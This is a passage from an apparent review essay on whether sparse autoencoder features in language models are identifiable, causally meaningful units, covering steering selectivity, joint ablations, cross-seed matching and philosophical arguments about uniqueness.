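*Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* examines this problem with feature sets of a fixed size *K*. It starts from a subspace found by distributed alignment search, a supervised method that looks for directions along which swapping activations between prompts changes the output as intended. It then restricts the swap to *K* features of a public SAE and measures how much of the effect remains. The experiments use Gemma and Qwen models, with further checks on Llama.

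The controls use random sets of *K* features. On multiple-choice questions, the selected features did better than random ones at some of the places tested. On RAVEL, random sets could recover the effect about as well as selected ones, so a high recovery score there doesn't show that the method has chosen meaningful features.

A companion paper, *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces*, tested the selection method on synthetic data where the correct features were known. The method found exactly those features even when others were correlated with them, while two simpler methods failed. Since the method can find the right set when there is one, the RAVEL result probably means that many different sets work.

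Two geometric properties of the dictionary predicted recovery with an *R*² of 0.89 on cases left out of the fit: how closely the span of the best *K* atoms matches the supervised subspace, and roughly how many directions the atoms spread over. Model size alone predicted recovery worse than always guessing the average (*R*² = −2.00). A large set of atoms captures part of any given direction by chance. For example, 500 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions capture on average about 22% of its squared length.

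A supervised subspace can also have the wrong label. In three instruction-tuned models, *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* found a subspace that seemed to represent whether arithmetic was correct and could be used to steer wrong judgements towards right ones. On new examples, a classifier could read the model's prediction from this subspace perfectly, but could read whether the arithmetic was actually correct only at chance. SAE features that recover such a subspace reproduce its effect and may also be given its wrong label.

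### Features that track one concept but change several

Changing a feature that responds to a single concept can still affect other concepts. To test this, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used a grammar to generate about 383,000 sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could make two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, more or less correlated by choosing which sentences to include. They then trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

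The first analysis was based only on when features were active. Most features helped predict at most one concept, so the SAEs scored high on disentanglement. But each concept was spread over many features, and classifiers needed at least ten of them before their performance levelled off.

If each feature tracks one concept, we might expect steering it to change only that concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues selected one feature for each concept value, the one with the largest estimated effect on a classifier at the model's last layer. They set it to five times its maximum in the training data, kept the reconstruction error in place, and measured the change in the classifiers for every concept. Their selectivity score is

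|change in the target value| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|

Steering usually moved the target in the intended direction but also changed unrelated concepts. With a correlation of only 0.1 in the training data, average selectivity was 0.27 to 0.33 on Pythia and 0.25 to 0.30 on Gemma. If the sum in the selectivity score covers every value of the other three concepts, it has seven to nine terms, and a selectivity of 0.25 means that a typical unrelated value changes about half as much as the target. Some individual features scored much higher, up to 0.89 on Pythia and 1.21 on Gemma.

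Raising the correlation to 0.9 left the overall pattern much the same, so correlated training data probably isn't the main cause. Sparse shift autoencoders should separate concepts better according to their theory, but they were clearly more selective only on Pythia at the higher correlation.

Steering a feature that responds only to sentiment can also change science, because the feature's encoder weights and atom can point in different directions. Suppose sentiment lies along (1, 0) and science along (0, 1). A feature with encoder weights (1, 0) responds only to sentiment, but if its atom is (0.8, 0.6), each unit of steering also adds 0.6 units of science. On ordinary sentences, other features can cancel this extra part, but steering changes one feature alone. Even with a pure sentiment atom, later layers might use sentiment to predict the domain, so steering could still affect science indirectly.

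Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an *R*² between 0.93 and 1.00. They call such features disjoint, but disjoint features are not necessarily independent. For example, suppose one feature adds 3 to the score for positive sentiment and 1 to the score for science, and another adds 1 and 3. Steering both adds 4 to each score, so the effects are perfectly additive even though each feature affects both concepts.

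This is good evidence that activity-based scores can't replace intervention tests, but weaker evidence about how selective steering could be. The activity scores cover all features, while the steering test uses one feature per concept value, chosen for its effect rather than for how well it tracks the concept. The outcomes are also classifier readings rather than text the models wrote, and the sentences are far less varied than ordinary language.

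### Predicting an effect from a feature's activity

The same gap appears with public SAEs and ordinary tasks. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a general reason for it in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Data recorded on natural prompts can show how the output changes along directions in which the activations vary, but not along other directions. An edit in one of those other directions could have any effect that the network's later layers allow.

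They tested single-feature edits in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming a country's language or subtracting two-digit numbers. They predicted the effect of an edit in two ways. The first used a regression of the model's output on the feature's activity across prompts. The second used the gradient, the output's sensitivity to a very small change in the activation, which takes one backward pass per prompt to compute. For features chosen by a standard selection method, the gradient-based effect was typically only 3% to 5% as large as the regression-based effect.

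When features were ablated one at a time, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases where there was any change, while the regression did so in only 17% to 35%. Part of this difference comes from the design, because the regression used only the last token while the ablation changed all tokens but the first, and a prediction of exactly zero counted as wrong. Still, the strength of a feature's association with an output was a poor guide to its effect.

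In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the strongest association barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the gap between association and causal effect but does not show how common that gap is.

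A feature's effect can also vary between prompts. Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time in many contexts and compared the resulting changes to Gemma-2-2B's output scores. Of the 1,167 TopK features from RAVEL with enough data, only 14 consistently pushed the output in one direction. About 36% had effects confined to a few directions. Only three of 239 features selected from tasks such as copying and rule-following had a single consistent direction, with a feature counted once for each task.

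The other features may still be meaningful. A feature that helps the model copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. It could be a real unit of the computation and still be useless as a fixed steering direction for any one word. A researcher who tests it on a few similar prompts could easily give it too narrow a label.

### Removing features together

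Some of the strongest causal evidence for SAE features comes from removing several at once. Hoang and colleagues selected features active on at least 90% of a task's examples, then removed them together at the last token of the prompt. They compared each set with 20 random sets of the same size, whose features were active about as often and as strongly. They tested only prompts the model had answered correctly, so accuracy before removal was 100%. The table gives the results for the TopK SAE.

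| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without the selected features | Average accuracy without random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word from an earlier sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Give the label for a set of trigger words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The selected features mattered more than the random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. The smallest difference was for a ReLU SAE on copying, with accuracies of 95.7% and 98.3%. Because the random features had similar activity, this is strong evidence that the selected sets carry something these tasks need. Hoang and colleagues note that the result doesn't show each feature in a set is necessary.

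Removing features one at a time could have missed some of these effects, because other features may compensate for the missing one. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that the model can also read the same information from more than one token, so an edit at one token may leave copies at others.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report that three nearly perpendicular features in Qwen3-1.7B appear to compensate for one another. The features are labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting 500 units of any one feature at every token left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they subtracted 500 units of all three, the model wrote sentences full of placeholders. They conclude that any one of the features can be replaced, but that the model needs at least some of them to write about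 concrete things.

The joint edit is larger, about 955 units in total length, so they also subtracted 1,000 units along random directions. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 responses to the joint edit and in 6 of 2,400 responses to the random edits, so the size of the edit alone can't explain the damage. But subtracting a fixed amount, unlike removing a feature, can push the feature's contribution far below zero, even on a recipe where the feature was inactive. The experiment shows that this combination of directions is especially harmful, but not that Qwen normally uses these features to write recipes.

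### Large edits and the reconstruction error

The edits in that experiment were more than 60% as long as the average activation on the prompts, which was 1,577 units. Edits of this size can produce effects that the feature never has in normal use. Guo and colleagues measured how the effect of steering changes with its strength. At strengths up to a feature's maximum observed activation, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features. At five times the maximum, the effect per unit of steering differed from the prediction by more than half for most of them. Mueller and colleagues' main results also use five times the maximum, so some of the interference they found may come from the size of the edits.

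A feature's apparent meaning can also change with steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature that was most active on statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, 87.5% of responses to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Adding 1,000 units of the feature's atom reduced that share to zero. At 500 units, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimers, although only a minority of those responses were fully coherent. On Gemma-2-2B, steering with a similar feature replaced disclaimers with statements about what "we" think, and the text remained coherent.

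They also found that common checks for broken text, which look for loops and unusual lengths, detected no problems in responses whose variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Researchers who rely on these checks could therefore count damaged text as a steering success. Steering with random directions also reduced the variety of words, by about a third, so comparing a feature with random directions of equal size is more informative than comparing it with no edit.

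Researchers disagree about how well SAE features steer models compared with simpler methods. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a benchmark in which simple baselines did better, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform them. The comparison matters for controlling models, but neither result would settle whether the features are units that the network uses, because a direction can steer a model well even if the model's activations never vary along it without intervention.

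Discarding the reconstruction error can make a feature's effect look too large, as in the earlier example of formal contracts. Keeping it can make the effect look too small, because the error may contain some of the concept that the ablation was supposed to remove. In the shrinkage example, the remaining tenth of the "French legal text" vector might be enough for later layers to detect the concept.

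Hoang and colleagues kept the reconstruction error when they removed sets of features. For single features, they left the error out and compared the reconstruction with and without the feature, so the loss of the error could not by itself count as the feature's effect. But in both conditions the network runs on altered activations, and the feature might have a different effect in the original network. Running an experiment both with and without the error would show whether its conclusion depends on this choice.

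### Do matched features have the same effect?

Gerasimov and colleagues' masking experiment showed that groups of stable features matter more in GPT-2 than groups of unstable ones, but it did not test whether a feature and its counterpart from another seed do the same thing. Li tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, by removing each feature and its match separately and comparing the changes in the model's final output. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

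Each setting had five SAEs with different seeds. In the table, a "close match" is a pair whose atoms and encoder weights both have a cosine similarity above 0.7.

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Matched pairs that pass | Close matches that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% | 33% |
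| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% | 58% |

No pair below the threshold for a close match passed in these settings. None passed when Li paired features with those of SAEs whose atoms stayed random (3,200 pairs in each setting), or when Li shuffled the matches between trained SAEs. This is strong evidence that features with close matches have much more similar effects than other features do. But 41% of close matches failed at DINOv2's layer 6, so a close match doesn't guarantee similar effects. The settings also differ in several ways. The SAEs for layer 6 used 552 features per token on average, compared with 76 at layer 11, so the low pass rate might come from the layer, the lack of sparsity or both.

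A researcher can usually predict the result without running the later layers. The mismatch between what two features add at the edited layer combines their directions, activity and strengths. Predictions based on this mismatch were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs, compared with up to 3.4% for predictions based on the cosines alone. In one case, two features had a mismatch of only 0.178 at the edited layer but 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images. Small differences can grow as they pass through the network, but this seems to be rare.

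Li also tried to replace a feature with a weighted sum of features from the other SAE. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs without a close match, and this worked for at most 11 of them. Most of the missing features had therefore not simply split into parts that a fixed sum could recombine. This doesn't rule out an ambiguous subspace. In the time-of-day example, no fixed sum of the "4 am", "noon" and "8 pm" features can reproduce "midnight" at every hour, although both dictionaries describe the same plane.

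Features can also have the same effect without that effect being important. Li's test includes features whose removal changes the output by as little as a ten-thousandth of its length. In toy models with known features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports that 9% of the features an excellent SAE had apparently recovered were causally inert, compared with up to 77% for a poor SAE.

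Li's results come only from image models, and language models might behave differently. This kind of test also can't detect an error that every SAE shares, such as combining penguins and Antarctica into a single feature.

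## Whether a feature must be unique to count as a real unit

Sceptics about SAE features can build an argument on how much SAEs differ from one another:

1. A real unit of a model does not depend on an investigator's arbitrary choices.
2. SAE features do depend on such choices, including the random seed, the dictionary size and the sparsity level.
3. Therefore SAE features are not real units of the model.

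Leask and colleagues accept much of the second premise, since they call the choice of dictionary size subjective. But they are unsure whether a model has canonical units at all, and think SAEs may be useful either way.

### Finding units or creating them

The first premise is plausible as a claim about which units exist, but a seed may affect only which ones researchers find. Two biologists who drag nets through the same lake will catch different fish, and all of the fish are real. Similarly, if a model has more real units than an SAE has atoms, each training run could recover a different subset of them. The sceptic therefore has to show that the choices create the features, not just that they affect which features are found.

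The reply implies that there are a very large number of real units. In Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of each SAE's 33,000 features had no counterpart in the other eight. If these came from a pool of real features, each with a 5% chance of turning up in any run, the pool would have to contain roughly 350,000 features in a single layer. A researcher could test this by training many more SAEs and checking whether the number of distinct features levels off. Stitching unmatched features into another run's SAE could also show whether they add information that SAE missed.

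In the time-of-day example, stitching would add nothing, because each set of three atoms already describes the whole plane. Whether a researcher gets "midnight" or "noon" depends only on the seed, so the sceptic is right about those atoms.

Disagreement between seeds supports the sceptic more than disagreement between sizes, because changing an SAE's size can change the level of detail, while nobody picks a random seed to get a particular level of detail. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that a larger SAE split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Choosing between one feature and three is partly a choice about how much detail to include, and both versions could describe something real.

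The second premise is also too broad. In GPT-2, about half of the features returned in nearly every run, so they hardly depend on the seed. They might still depend on the training data, the type of SAE and *k*, which were the same in all those runs. Researchers have measured persistence across seeds, sizes and datasets separately, mostly on different models, so we don't know how many features would survive changes to all three at once. The sceptical argument would not apply to features that did, but they could still be wrong, because all SAEs might share the same error.

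### One true set of features

Realists hold that a model has one true set of atomic features and that better SAEs get closer to it. Peng and colleagues give this view its best support, because their theory predicts that common features persist as dictionaries grow, and many did. They also found that adding clusters in *k*-means made all the clusters shrink, while larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad features and added narrower ones. Their largest SAE for the Gemini model had 114,762 pairs of parent and child features, some of which formed chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns.

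Peng and colleagues compare this to human languages, nearly all of which have words for things like "river", "knee" and "red". They suggest that any efficient system for describing many situations in few words will tend towards the same concepts. But languages may share these words because their speakers have similar bodies and surroundings. SAEs may likewise learn the same features because of patterns in the text, whether or not the network uses those patterns as units.

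The uniqueness theorem shows that if a model's activations have a certain sparse structure, no rival dictionary is as efficient, but it does not show that atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that, because real SAEs vary so much, such a strong conclusion could be taken as evidence against the assumption. They answer that small SAEs learn "molecules", blends that separate into atoms once the dictionary is large enough and *k* is suitable. Unless someone states in advance how large is large enough, a realist can attribute any remaining blend to a dictionary that is still too small. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted the size at which a particular blend should separate.

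### Consistency and usefulness

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs before trying to settle whether features are atomic or complete. If features change with every run, other groups can't easily reproduce a finding, and researchers have to label each new dictionary from scratch. Consistency also matters when a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the features. Outsiders can't check the data, but they can be more confident in a feature that appeared in several runs.

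Publishing the SAE solves part of this problem, because anyone can then test the same atom, even if no other run would produce it. Consistency becomes necessary when the claim is about the model rather than about one SAE. Song and colleagues also say that steering, unlearning and ablation assume consistent features. This seems too strong, because a second SAE can't change the effect of adding a fixed direction to a model's activations. Consistency is needed, however, to infer from a successful edit that the direction is "the" feature for some concept.

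Pragmatists judge a decomposition by its results. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe a version by Nanda and colleagues, who recommend choosing test tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, such as safer models. Several successes support this approach. For example, concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program helped grandmasters improve their play. Lindsey gives practical reasons for a similar change of priorities at Anthropic. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and investigators who need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved can't wait for a complete list of its features.

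Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. This is a good reason to test on data where concepts such as sentiment and topic vary separately, but it doesn't show that the features must be unique, because two different dictionaries could both give reliable detectors. Researchers can use identifiability theory to find which change in the data would expose a failure.

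### What an investigator is able to do

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues propose treating identifiability as relative to the available interactions, which they call affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson. On this view, identifiability concerns which entities we can recover, not which exist. In their example, only one of two iron filings is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a researcher who can only record activations may be unable to separate two features that an intervention would distinguish.

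This explains why the same feature can look unique in one study and ambiguous in another, and it suggests a way to test ambiguous cases. In the time-of-day example, the recorded activations fit both sets of atoms equally well. A researcher could move the activation around the circle in small steps and watch the output. If the output changed abruptly at a few particular times, those times would have a special role in the later layers. If it changed smoothly all the way round, there would be no reason to prefer "midnight" to "4 am".

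A realist can accept all of this, since one filing was magnetised before anyone brought a magnet. The example shows that what we can know depends on our tools, but it doesn't show that the facts do. If every possible interaction failed to separate two descriptions, whether anything remained to be discovered would be a philosophical question. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues lean towards structuralism, the view that science gives us knowledge of relations rather than of things in themselves. Research on SAEs is far from having tried every possible interaction, because most studies use only a few kinds.

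### Subspaces as units

If several sets of atoms describe a plane equally well, we could treat the plane as the unit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues note that classifiers trained on different datasets may find different directions for one concept because each captures only part of a multidimensional representation. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of Goodfire describes a method that finds such subspaces without labels. In image models, it represents a rabbit with a few dimensions instead of one, and the ears and face lie in different places within them.

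The subspace view fits concepts such as times, colours and temperatures, and it treats SAEs that differ only in their axes as agreeing. But it still needs a way to decide where one subspace ends and the next begins. The space of all activations, for example, is the same in every analysis but explains nothing. The unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective rank of about 500 in a 768-dimensional space. A random 500-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 65% of the squared length of any direction, so a subspace of that size is hardly a unit. To be useful, a subspace has to be small, recur across runs, and vary or have effects separately from the rest of the activations.

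### Neurons as a comparison

The neurons in a feed-forward layer are units that no investigator chooses, because the network's nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Suppose a layer has two neurons and applies ReLU to each. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same input becomes (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so a layer that applied ReLU along the rotated axes would compute a different function. The neurons are the same in every analysis of the network, so the sceptic's second premise is false for them.

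Being fixed doesn't make neurons meaningful, since the neurons of an untrained network are just as fixed and have learned nothing. The case that trained neurons are meaningful rests on other evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in these groups to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. In a test against random text, a language model given written descriptions of the neurons could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage.

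What a neuron represents can depend on how an investigator describes it. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether it has one function or several depends on what we count as one function and how much weight we give to weak activations. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Because a neuron can produce the same output for unrelated inputs, Tigges and colleagues classify neurons by their role in the computation, and they still find that some are polysemantic.

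Neurons also split in a way that resembles feature splitting. When Cammarata trained versions of an image model at different sizes, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had neurons for specific cars. But unlike these versions, which are different networks, SAEs of different sizes are different descriptions of the same network.

A single neuron may be too small a unit for some explanations. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation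 of one token could therefore be very long even if every neuron in it were clear.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Tigges and colleagues published their measurements three weeks later, so the neuron view now has more support. But that support comes from how well neurons predict and affect behaviour, and SAE features need the same kind of evidence.

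### Four hard cases

A feature may appear in every training run even though removing it never changes the output. Such a feature is a real pattern in the activations, and a researcher can use it to predict what the input contains. But calling it a unit of the model's computation would go beyond the evidence, because it might record something about the text that later layers ignore. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend testing an explanation against specific alternatives. Here, the alternatives would include a backup feature that takes over after the removal, and an effect on outputs that nobody measured. If tests for both still find no effect, we should say that the model carries this information but doesn't appear to use it.

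The second case is a feature that has a clear effect but belongs to only one of many equally good bases. Suppose adding the "noon" atom makes a model write about midday. The effect is real, and so is the position in the plane that the atom points to, but the model need not have a separate variable for noon, because another SAE could produce the same change by combining "10 am" and "2 pm". Moving the activation in this direction makes the model write about midday whichever dictionary we use, but a count such as "three time-of-day features" depends on the dictionary. In this case the plane is a better candidate for the unit than the atom.

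A feature can be unique and still combine two concepts, as "blue square" does in the dictionary of nine coloured shapes. That feature's uniqueness depends on the dataset and on the requirement that *k* = 1, so it can't show that the network treats the combination as a unit. A researcher could test this by changing only the blue part of the activation. If the model's answers about colour change while its answers about shape stay the same, the network uses the parts separately and the feature is a blend. But some combinations may be real units. A network that can match each colour to its shape in a scene must represent more than the separate concepts, and a "blue square" feature is one way to do that. If later layers respond to the combination in a way that the two parts can't explain, the combined feature should count as a real unit.

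The last case is a rare feature that only one run finds, such as a feature for an unusual type of dangerous request. Under Peng and colleagues' theory, small dictionaries have room only for the more common features, so a rare one could be real and still be missing from most runs. It could also be an accident. A researcher who searches 16,384 features with a test that has a 1% false-positive rate should expect about 164 to pass by chance. The researcher can treat the feature as a hypothesis and test it on new examples, using a criterion chosen beforehand. This doesn't require another SAE, because the direction is now fixed and the researcher can measure what it predicts and what happens when it changes. If the feature passes, its absence from other runs is more likely due to the SAEs than to the feature itself. Finding it again in larger SAEs, or in SAEs trained on data with more such requests,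 would then help show whether this exact direction is special or whether many nearby ones would work as well.

### Which uses require uniqueness

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that the degree of identifiability needed depends on the task. A yes-or-no classifier works even if we know the features only up to an invertible linear map and a shift. Steering may need only the right subspace, whereas editing a particular piece of knowledge requires individual features. They present this as a proposal and ask which requirements hold in practice. The table extends their proposal to four common uses of SAEs.

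| Use | Conditions that matter most | Is a unique feature necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The feature suggests something that researchers can test separately | No |
| Monitoring | Few misses and false alarms on new kinds of input | No, if the SAE stays fixed |
| Editing | The intended effect at realistic strengths, with few side effects | Usually not, but the right subspace is |
| Claims about the model's own units | Stability, separation from other concepts, and a causal role | Yes, up to a stated equivalence class |

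Exploratory work can tolerate the most error. If a researcher is reading through features to find out why a model gave a strange answer, and one of them turns out to be an artifact, the researcher loses only some time, as long as the explanation is tested independently.

For monitoring, absorption is a more serious problem than non-uniqueness. A "bird" feature that is inactive on penguins would miss them every time, even if every training run produced it. Non-uniqueness does mean that an operator who retrains the SAE would have to validate the monitor again, because the old feature may not return. Other detectors may work better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons, although fixed by the architecture, usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

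For editing, the same work found that steering a model with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods, so very different directions can give similar control. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues are probably right that some edits need individual features. For example, changing the capital of one country without changing any others requires a direction that separates that fact from similar ones. But several directions might separate it equally well, and the edit should be judged by whether the other facts stay the same, including when questions are paraphrased.

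Claims about the model's own units need the most support, though the amount depends on the wording. "This direction affects refusal on these prompts" needs only evidence from an intervention. "The model represents harmfulness separately from topic" also needs evidence that the two can vary and have effects independently, but any axes that separate them would be enough. "The model has 16,000 features at this layer" would require a unique, complete and atomic dictionary, and a feature count that stays the same when researchers change the size of the SAE.
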